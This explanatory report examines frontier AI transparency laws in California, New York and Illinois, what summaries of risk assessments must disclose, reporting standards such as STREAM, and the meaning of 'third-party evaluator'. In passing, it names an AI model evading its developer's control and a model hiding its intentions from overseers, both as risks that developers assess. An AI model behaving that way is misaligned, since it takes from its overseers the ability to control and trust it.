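# Transparency reports for frontier AI models and the disclosure of third-party evaluation

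## The laws and the reports they require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of very large artificial intelligence models to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model. Every developer covered by these laws must give some basic facts about the model. The largest developers must also summarise how they assessed it for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The European Union has a parallel system in which developers send a fuller document, the Model Report, to a regulator.

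Developers published similar reports before any state required them. Large companies usually release a new model with a system card, or model card, which is the developer's own account of the model's capabilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The cards differ greatly in depth. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, warned that these differences can give readers the false impression that some models are inherently safer than others.

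California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which most people call SB 53 after the bill, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). New York and Illinois adopted much of its wording.

### Frontier models and their developers

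The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic). The count covers the original training run and everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). For example, a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but it becomes a frontier model if the company uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, because the total is then 1.1 × 10^26.

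That threshold is ten times the one at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the Assembly committee that companies working at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory can count as large because of its group's revenue.

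Both the revenue and computing-power thresholds have critics. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that a revenue threshold subjects small companies with dangerous models to weaker requirements, and they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential model. The governor's own expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics. Anthropic, the only frontier developer among the bill's listed supporters, answered that smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models and should not bear the regulatory burden. The same experts thought computing power worked best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely. The legislature kept both thresholds but made them open to revision. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's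 *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, which only the legislature can make.

### Catastrophic risk

The phrase has a narrower meaning in the statute than in ordinary speech. The risk must be foreseeable and material. A frontier model must stand to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. And the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

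- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

Some cases that sound catastrophic fall outside this definition. If a criminal gang uses a model to write attack code but directs every step of the attack itself, humans are supervising the conduct, so the cyberattack clause does not apply, however large the damage. An earlier draft would have covered the gang's model because it included any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each total $2 billion but probably do not count as a single incident. The earlier draft used the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

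The statute also expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm from a combination of programs to which the model did not materially contribute. The exclusion most relevant to testing covers information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. An assessor who finds that a model explains a step in making a pathogen must therefore ask whether a textbook or search engine would have explained it about as well. This fits the expert group's advice to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to existing risks.

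The definition does not cover bias, loss of privacy, copyright infringement or job losses. A developer may discuss them in a system card, but the transparency report does not have to address them.

### What the report contains

The duty itself sits in section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code. It applies whenever a frontier developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and the developer must publish before that moment or at the same time. Every frontier developer, large or small, gives seven items:

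1. the address of its website;
2. a way for a person to contact it;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions or conditions on use.

None of the seven concerns danger. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million could comply with a single page that never mentions risk.

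A large frontier developer adds summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its frontier AI framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

The four summaries therefore depend heavily on the frontier AI framework, a set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk that a large frontier developer has to write, publish and comply with. The statute lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the developer takes in response, and its approach to using third parties to assess both. The legislature set no minimum for any of these and only required developers to describe their approach and follow it.

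A developer must summarise in its report only the assessments it carried out under its framework, so a developer with a narrow framework has less to report. The developer must also explain in the framework how it decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, so it largely determines when a new report is due.

California's list of definitions also omits two key terms, "summary" and "third-party evaluator". A developer may put the required information in a system card instead of a separate document. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. The strictest limit on content is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements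 that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The legislature encourages, but explicitly does not require, disclosure that meets or exceeds industry best practice.

### Deployment and use inside the company

The reporting requirements apply when a developer deploys a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Selling access over the internet counts as deployment, as does posting the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to download. A release to a few chosen customers also counts, because the statute sets no minimum number of third parties.

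Giving the model to someone whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Without that exception, a developer that gave an outside laboratory early access for testing would have to publish its transparency report before the tests began.

Use by the company's own staff is not deployment either, and this is the larger gap. A developer can use a new model internally for months to write code and do research without having to disclose anything to the public. The Assembly staff thought the most serious risks might emerge during this period, before any release. The law separately requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates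 in writing.

These summaries are confidential. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized, aggregated yearly report on critical safety incidents, but the statute does not require it to include anything from the internal-use summaries. Transparency reports cover only released models and are published at release, so their readers may not see what the company concluded about a model while only its employees had access to it.

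Until September 2025, the bill required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. The trade associations objected even to the confidential version that replaced this requirement, calling the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the files.

### How California settled on disclosure

SB 53 was Senator Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047 of 2024, would have regulated conduct directly. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and created a new state board to oversee these requirements.

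Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security", and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. Wiener's bill the following year still used a computing-power threshold and added a revenue threshold. The main difference is that it requires much less of the companies above the thresholds.

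After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. It published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 16 July hearing, which shares its title with the September analysis, quotes the report at length. In the quoted passages, the working group argues for disclosure because developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do. It cites the example of the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes cancer and concealed it, and concludes that officials and outside experts should be able to see a developer's internal risk findings.

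Disclosure also suits a field where the evidence is thin, because the state does not have to choose technical standards that may soon prove wrong. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The leading companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

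However, the working group did not think disclosure was enough. A developer can disclose only what it knows, and the group considered developers alone "simply inadequate" to understand the risks of such a new technology. It called third-party assessment essential because it could involve a large number and variety of people who have no commercial ties to the developer.

The bill's text of 8 July had no audit requirement. At the hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to committee amendments requiring an independent auditor to check each year whether each large developer was complying with its own safety protocol. The duty would have started only in 2030, to give the auditing market time to grow. Stakeholders who commented on the working group's draft report in March 2025 had been unsure that enough qualified auditors existed. Amendments of 5 September removed the audits. The staff analysis from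 that month attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns" and lists many more: the revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors, including outside testers and auditors, lost their whistleblower protection.

For readers of transparency reports, the less conspicuous cut to disclosure requirements may matter more than the loss of the audits. The July text would have required developers to disclose how much time and access each contracted third party had before deployment, whether that party was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on its work or on its freedom to discuss the results. Developers would also have had to explain their reasons for deploying the model and the limitations of the assessments behind that decision. The enacted law replaces all the detail about third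 parties with one phrase about the "extent" of their involvement.

In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audit provisions could return under California's next governor. He thought it was too early to judge the law, which was a month old.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment, signed the act on 19 December 2025, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. These dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

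Law firms have given conflicting thresholds for the New York act, but the amending bill settles the question. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (S 8828, 2026) replaces the article that Hochul first signed with one that uses California's thresholds of more than 10^26 operations for a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue for a large frontier developer. It also uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and, almost word for word, the same seven items and four summaries. The act as first passed required independent audits but no transparency report, so the amendment brought New York's approach much closer to California's.

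The New York and California laws differ mostly in what they require outside the report itself. New York requires a large frontier developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the subjects in its framework, a phrase California's law doesn't include. The developer must also send confidential internal-use summaries to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule. Critical safety incidents must be reported to that office within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires a disclosure statement that California does not. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file, which it must renew at least every two years.

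Illinois followed on 29 May 2026, when its General Assembly passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, now law as *Public Act 104-0538*. Its transparency-report provision opens in the same terms as California's, with the same trigger and the same division between frontier developers and large ones. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms that the provision requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. Illinois also adopted an annual independent audit requirement, which California had dropped. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* calls it the first of its kind.

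The start date of the Illinois reporting duty is less certain, as law firms have published different dates. The binding date is the one in the text of the Public Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
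| Main duties | Transparency report; framework; confidential internal-use summaries | The same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Transparency report; framework; annual independent audit |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enacted 2026; law firms differ on the start of reporting |

New York's date comes from the state's official statute page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Before that date, a developer that publishes the four summaries in New York does so either because California requires them or by choice.

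### Federal pre-emption

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law to displace these statutes as of 26 October 2026, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned Addicting Info explainer of that date. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). But Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* advises companies that the state laws remain enforceable until a court rules otherwise. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, and would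 replace their rules with federal disclosure duties and an audit every six months.

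## What a summary of an assessment and its results has to contain

As long as the state laws remain in force, a large frontier developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. California's law does not define "summary", so how much a reader learns depends on what the developer counts as an assessment or a result, and how much of each it discloses.

### Evaluation, assessment, result and determination

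An evaluation is a test of a model, such as a set of exam questions on virology or an expert's attempt to get dangerous help from it. An assessment is a broader judgment of a risk, based on evaluations, threat analysis (who might misuse the model and what obstacles they face), and how well the safeguards work. A determination is a developer's decision about whether a model has reached a threshold in the developer's framework.

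The statute requires a summary of "the results of those assessments". The result of an evaluation is usually a score, but the result of an assessment is a conclusion, often the determination itself. A developer could therefore argue that it has reported its results by stating its conclusion, even if it gives no test scores.

A developer's determination of whether a model has reached a threshold depends on more than the score. Two developers could get the same score and reach opposite determinations because their thresholds differ, or because one suspects that its test was too hard to reveal much. A developer may also treat a model as having reached a threshold as a precaution when the tests are inconclusive.

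The duty to summarise covers only assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's own framework, in AGORA's text of the law, or "as part of" it, in the law firm Goodwin's paraphrase. Suppose a company's framework requires assessments for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its researchers also spend a month testing whether the model can hide its intentions from the people overseeing it, which the framework does not mention. The company must summarise the first two assessments but can leave the third out of the report, even if the findings were alarming. If the framework had required the third assessment and the company had skipped it, there would be nothing to summarise, but the company would have violated the legal requirement to follow its framework.

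This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. The main check is that a developer must publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. But a company could narrow its framework on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the new framework at the end of the month. Until then, readers would be comparing the transparency report with an outdated framework.

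*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the first choices California has to make. That choice will also affect how much the transparency reports contain.

### Three summaries of one test

Suppose a company has built a frontier model called Larch. Under the company's framework, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it can break into a well-defended company network with no human help. Staff build a mock network and have Larch attack it 40 times, and it fails every time. After considering this result and how criminals might use the model, the company determines that Larch is below the threshold.

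The shortest summary might read:

> We assessed Larch for catastrophic cyber risk under our framework and found that it is below our threshold.

A reader can look up the threshold in the published framework but can check almost nothing else. Nothing in the sentence shows that anyone ran a test. The company could have written the same words if Larch had succeeded five times and the framework had set the threshold at ten.

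A middling summary gives the test and the score:

> We tested whether Larch could break into a simulated company network without human help. It failed in all 40 attempts. We also reviewed how attackers might use it, and concluded that Larch is below our threshold for autonomous cyberattacks.

The reader can now compare the test with the one the framework promised. The reader can also consider whether 40 failures justify the conclusion, since 40 failures do not prove that the success rate is zero. But the reader cannot tell why Larch failed. It may have lacked the skill or an ordinary hacking tool it needed, refused to take part, or run out of time. The network may also have been too hard for most human professionals.

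A full summary would answer most of these questions:

> The mock network had 12 machines, and Larch succeeded if it read a marked file on the last one. We ran 40 attempts with a copy of the model saved on 27 February, after removing its training to refuse harmful requests. The version we released had two more weeks of training and scored 3 points higher on a public test of hacking skill. Larch had standard attack tools and up to 2 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. Nine attempts hit that limit, and the best one reached the seventh machine. Two professional testers finished the task in 11 and 14 hours. We had decided in advance that two successes would put Larch above the threshold. One of our five reviewers thought the token limit was too low. The team had eight days to study the results before release.

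This summary gives readers reason to think that a longer test of the final model might have gone differently. Nine attempts ended because of the token limit, one reviewer objected to that limit, and the released model was slightly stronger than the one the company tested. Another laboratory could build a similar network and repeat the test, but readers still have to trust the company that the 40 attempts happened as described.

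The middling summary seems to satisfy the statute comfortably, and the full one goes well beyond what it requires. It is less clear whether the one-line version is enough. The law sets no minimum length, the sentence mentions both an assessment and a result, and the California Assembly's analysis described the bill as "a very light-touch approach". But the statute lists the assessments and their results separately, so a sentence that gives only a conclusion arguably summarises the result and leaves out the assessment. The legislature also wrote in its findings that it wanted "standardized, and objective reporting". The stricter reading fits the text better, but it might require only a few more words about what the company assessed and how.

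The ban on materially misleading statements could encourage companies to write shorter summaries. A company that writes "Larch cannot break into a network" after 40 failed attempts claims more than those attempts can show. If a company gives only its conclusion, it makes fewer statements that anyone could later challenge.

### Which releases need a report, and what it covers

Larch was a new model, and the company tested it shortly before releasing it. Other cases are less tidy.

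Suppose the company next releases Larch 2 and does not repeat the network test, because the two models perform about equally well on general benchmarks. The law calls for assessments of the risks "from the frontier model", meaning the model the company is about to deploy, so Larch's old score is not by itself an assessment of Larch 2. If the framework allows the company to rely on an earlier assessment when two models are similar enough, the comparison between the models is the assessment of Larch 2, and the report should summarise it. If the framework requires new tests, the company has broken it. Either way, reporting "0 of 40" for Larch 2 without saying that the older model made those attempts would risk breaching the ban on misleading statements.

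The same problem can arise within a single model. A company may test a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training, while training continues. The statute does not specify which version the company has to test, or require it to tell readers which one it used. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), warns that earlier versions are often less capable than the final model.

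However, an unreleased version can be the better one to test. Testing a version without safeguards shows what a user might get from the released model by tricking it past its safeguards. But removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model whose safeguarded version scored higher on two chemical and biological evaluations than the version without safeguards. A reader who learns only that the company tested "Larch" cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low for the released product.

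A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but each large developer sets its own test for what counts as substantial. Suppose Larch's developer requires a 10% improvement on an internal index of skills. An update that raises the score by 9% then needs no report. If the company compares each update only with the previous version, three such updates raise the score by about 30% (1.09 × 1.09 × 1.09 ≈ 1.30) without a report. Comparing each update with the last model that had a report would close this gap, but the statute does not require it.

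Larch may also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, for example if the company loosens a filter that blocks questions about hacking or gives Larch a web browser. The statute refers to a modified version of the *model*, so the company could argue that these changes don't require a new report.

Releasing Larch to ten chosen banks counts as deployment, so the company must publish its report by then. If it opens the same model to everyone months later, the text does not clearly require a second report, because Larch is neither new nor modified. Yet the first assessment may have relied on the customers being few and trustworthy. Unless the framework calls for a new assessment before a wider release, the only public report may be the one written for the release to the banks.

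The company might also claim that the banks were testing Larch, since the statute does not count access for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating a model as deployment. A bank that uses Larch every day to check its software and occasionally reports a fault is a customer, while a security firm that only attacks Larch and reports what it finds is an evaluator. A trial programme in which companies build products with the model and fill in weekly questionnaires falls between the two, and the statute has no test for which purpose is primary.

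If the company never lets anyone outside use Larch, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the model, and it sends any summary of its internal-use assessments to the state in confidence. If it later sells a smaller model that it trained on Larch's output, Larch still needs no report, and the smaller model needs one only if it passes the computing threshold itself.

It is less clear whether the public report must cover the internal assessment if the company eventually releases Larch. The report must cover assessments of risk from the model under the framework, and that wording is broad enough to include work the company did while only its staff had access. But the legislature created a separate, confidential route for internal-use assessments, and a company could reasonably argue that they belong only there.

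### System cards, redactions and best practice

The clause that lets a system card serve as the transparency report affects only where the required information appears. Even a long system card does not meet the requirement if it leaves out the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The clause can make a report harder to interpret, because a system card may mix assessments that the framework requires with tests that the company ran for other reasons. Unless the company labels them, a reader cannot tell which ones the company must report for the next model and which it could drop without saying so.

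Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* permits redactions for secrecy, security, or compliance with another federal or state law. A developer must justify its redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

In Larch's full summary, for example, the company might black out the name of the software flaw that helped the model reach the seventh machine, and explain that it had removed the name of an unrepaired flaw to protect public safety. Readers would then know what kind of detail was missing and why. The company would still have the original if an investigator later asked for it, but the clause gives the public no right to see it. Redacting the score would be much harder to justify, because "0 of 40" would be of little help to an attacker or a competitor.

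These rules apply when a developer redacts something from a document, but every summary leaves things out without redacting them. If a developer never mentions a token limit, for example, it owes no explanation, and this clause does not require it to keep a record. A developer therefore has more to justify if it blacks out one line of a full summary than if it writes only one sentence.

Goodwin says developers may also redact the internal-use summaries they send to the state. That reading seems broader than the statute's text, because the redaction clause covers only documents that a developer "publishes", and these summaries are confidential.

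The law encourages developers to match industry best practice but does not require it or name any particular practice. However, a developer's framework must describe how it incorporates standards and best practices, and the developer must comply with its framework. If it commits there to a particular reporting standard, it must then follow that standard.

### Two reporting standards and the reports they examined

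STREAM is one candidate for such a promise. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemical and biological dangers. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

1. *Threat relevance:* the capability and the threat that the test addresses, the scores that would suggest the danger is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer.
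2. *Construction and grading:* the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far the graders agreed.
3. *Elicitation* (the work of bringing out the most a model can do): the version tested, the safeguards active at the time, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.
4. *Performance:* average or best scores, the margin of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
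5. *Baseline:* how human experts did on the same test, who they were and how long they had, or why the developer made no such comparison.
6. *Interpretation:* the conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, a forecast for the near future, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement.

Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. Each criterion has a minimum level and a level for full credit. To meet the minimum for the model version tested, the report must state which version it was, whether it matched the released one, and to what extent it had the released model's safeguards. If the developer tested only a different version, full credit also requires an estimate of how the two differ in ability. All of this information must be in the report itself. For example, a developer gets no credit for human scores given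 in the paper that introduced a benchmark unless the report repeats them.

Under STREAM, a developer can withhold a dangerous detail without losing credit if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that body. California's law requires only the developer's own justification for withholding information.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum on at least one benchmark. For any single benchmark, the o3 report met at most 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave a sample question,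 full details of elicitation or the conditions that would have overturned its conclusion.

One of their examples shows how much the format of a test can matter. The o3 report listed the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of the original report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work. OpenAI disclosed which format it used but did not explain how the easier format might affect the result. SecureBio had not published its recommended method at the time.

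The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the humans took a harder version of one test, but it gives readers a much better idea of what the scores mean than a comparison with an older Gemini model.

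All three authors also helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, although they sent their findings to the companies for comment. They deliberately chose three reports that were among the most detailed of the time, all published before STREAM existed and before California's law took effect. Their figures therefore cannot show how developers report now, and the authors had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

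*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger and more general set of results. The researchers reviewed 52 papers to work out what should accompany a published evaluation, from its design to the later maintenance of its data. They then built a tool that gathers public results and checks whether a reader has the settings needed to repeat the test, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. By June 2026 the tool covered 5,816 models and about 102,000 results.

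For an ordinary test, the repeatability check requires only the model's temperature (a setting that controls how random its answers are) and the maximum length of its output. For tests of agents, in which a model works through many steps as Larch did, it also requires the plan and limits of the test. At least one of these items was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Every combination that involved an agent test lacked both the plan and the limits.

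The tool had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

When reports omit test settings, it is hard to explain why scores disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, one organisation reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and another 61.8%.

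These figures cover public reporting in general, including many benchmarks unrelated to catastrophic risk, and some gaps may come from the tools that collected the results. The figures still suggest that developers will not usually publish test settings unless asked to, and California's law does not require them to do so.

| | California's minimum | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Catastrophic risks assessed under the framework | Capability, type of attacker and route to harm | Purpose and limitations of the benchmark |
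| Result | Result of the assessment; no explicit demand for a score | Scores, uncertainty and number of runs | Score and metric; uncertainty optional |
| Version tested | Not mentioned | Version, and how it differs from the released model | Model name and identifier |
| Test conditions | Not mentioned | Safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits | Temperature and output length; plan and limits for agent tests |
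| Comparison | Not mentioned | Human experts, or a reasoned alternative | Baseline results |
| What would change the conclusion | Not mentioned | Required, with whether the developer fixed it in advance | Link to a plan registered before the test |
| Outsiders | Extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | Statement from an independent body about withheld details | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score |

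Neither standard measures safety. A developer could describe a badly designed test in full detail and earn full marks from STREAM, and Reuel and colleagues worry that companies will present a complete report as proof of a rigorous evaluation. A complete report does give outsiders a chance to notice that the test was bad.

Developers could add most of the missing information with little effort. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. Stating what would have changed the conclusion is harder, because the statement is much less convincing unless the company decides on it before seeing the results. In its Opus 4 report, Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the scores would combine into a different decision. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the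 evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. They ask only that a developer publish in advance an indicative set of results that would make it raise its estimate of the risk, which it could revise as it learns more.

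## Who counts as a third-party evaluator

Outside evaluators can make readers less dependent on a developer's account of its own tests, but California's law does not specify who qualifies as a "third-party evaluator".

New York adopted the phrase along with California's other wording. Illinois's wording is slightly more informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes two of its provisions. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses "third parties" to assess catastrophic risk, and every year it must "retain a third party to perform an independent audit". Neither passage explains what makes a party "third". But a company that retains an auditor normally pays it, so the legislature evidently thought that a paid firm could be a third party, and even an independent one.

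California's drafting history also suggests that a third party need not be independent. Legislators cut from the bill a duty to disclose whether each contracted third party was independent. That duty would have been pointless if only independent bodies could be third parties. The shorter phrase that replaced it probably has the same broad meaning.

Governments have also begun to publish guidance for evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but its guidance does not determine the meaning of terms in a California statute.

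### The California Report and the EU Code

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the working group that advised California's governor, uses a much stricter definition. It counts an evaluation as third-party only if the evaluators have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Evaluation by the developer itself is first-party, and evaluation by contractors it hires is second-party.

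The developer of Larch, the imaginary model, carried out a first-party evaluation when it had the model attack a mock company network 40 times. If the developer hires a security firm to repeat the test, the firm is a second party. A university laboratory that buys ordinary access to Larch and repeats the test with its own money is a third party.

This definition fits badly with a report that a developer must publish by the day of release. Before then, outsiders need the developer's permission to test the model, which usually comes with a contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe these contracts as individually negotiated and strictly confidential. If having a contract disqualifies an evaluator, hardly anyone who tests a model before release is a third party, and most developers could truthfully report that no third-party evaluators were involved.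 A court would probably avoid a reading that gave the requirement so little effect.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommend telling the public how much time and access outside testers had before a model's release, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. Readers could then decide how much weight to give a paid evaluator's findings.

Developers can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. The code calls an evaluator "independent external" if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from the signatory's control in reaching its conclusions. A contract or a fee does not automatically disqualify an evaluator. A fee from one developer would make a five-person start-up with no other clients financially dependent, but not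 a testing company with 200 clients.

"Operational" dependence is harder to define. Every pre-release evaluator depends on the developer for access to the model, so the word must mean something narrower, perhaps reliance on the developer's staff or equipment to do the work.

### Four properties of an outside evaluator

People who call an evaluator "third-party" may have any of four properties in mind:

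- *Organisational separateness:* the evaluator is not part of the developer, and the same owner does not control both.
- *Financial independence:* the evaluator could afford to lose the developer's money.
- *Freedom to choose the questions:* the evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and what counts as a bad result.
- *Freedom to publish:* the evaluator can release its findings, including unfavourable ones, without the developer's approval.

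Separateness is the easiest to check, although labels can mislead. Some companies call their internal audit team independent because it has some distance from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider that enough. A developer's sister company is a separate legal entity, but the state laws already combine affiliates' revenue, so it would be odd to treat one as a third party here.

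An evaluator can also be free to reach its own conclusions but not to publish them. It could conclude without pressure that Larch is dangerous, yet be bound by contract to tell only the developer. The EU definition protects the evaluator's freedom to reach that conclusion but does not by itself allow publication.

The table applies the four properties to some common kinds of evaluator.

| Evaluator | Separate organisation | Financially independent | Chooses the questions | Can publish |
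|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm paid for the test | Yes | Depends on the developer's share of its income | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Firm that also sells the developer training environments | Yes | Doubtful | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Non-profit with free model credits and no fee | Yes | Mostly, but it needs continued access | Depends on the access agreement | Depends on the access agreement |
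| Government institute | Yes | Yes | Within the scope agreed with the developer | Subject to agreements and official secrecy |
| Individual experts under non-disclosure agreements | Yes | Usually | No, if the developer sets the tasks | No |
| Outsiders testing after release without permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they risk a ban or legal action |

### Money and access

Brundage and colleagues insist that an evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. They don't think this is enough, because an evaluator may still expect favourable findings to bring more work. The developer's share of the evaluator's income therefore matters too. In other fields, independence rules typically treat a client as a potential threat once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

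If the security firm earns $4 million a year and charges $300,000 to test Larch, Larch's developer provides 7.5% of the firm's income. If the developer releases three models a year and hires the firm to test each one, the share rises to 22.5%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the usual limits on this share would work for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that a specialist firm could hardly avoid exceeding them.

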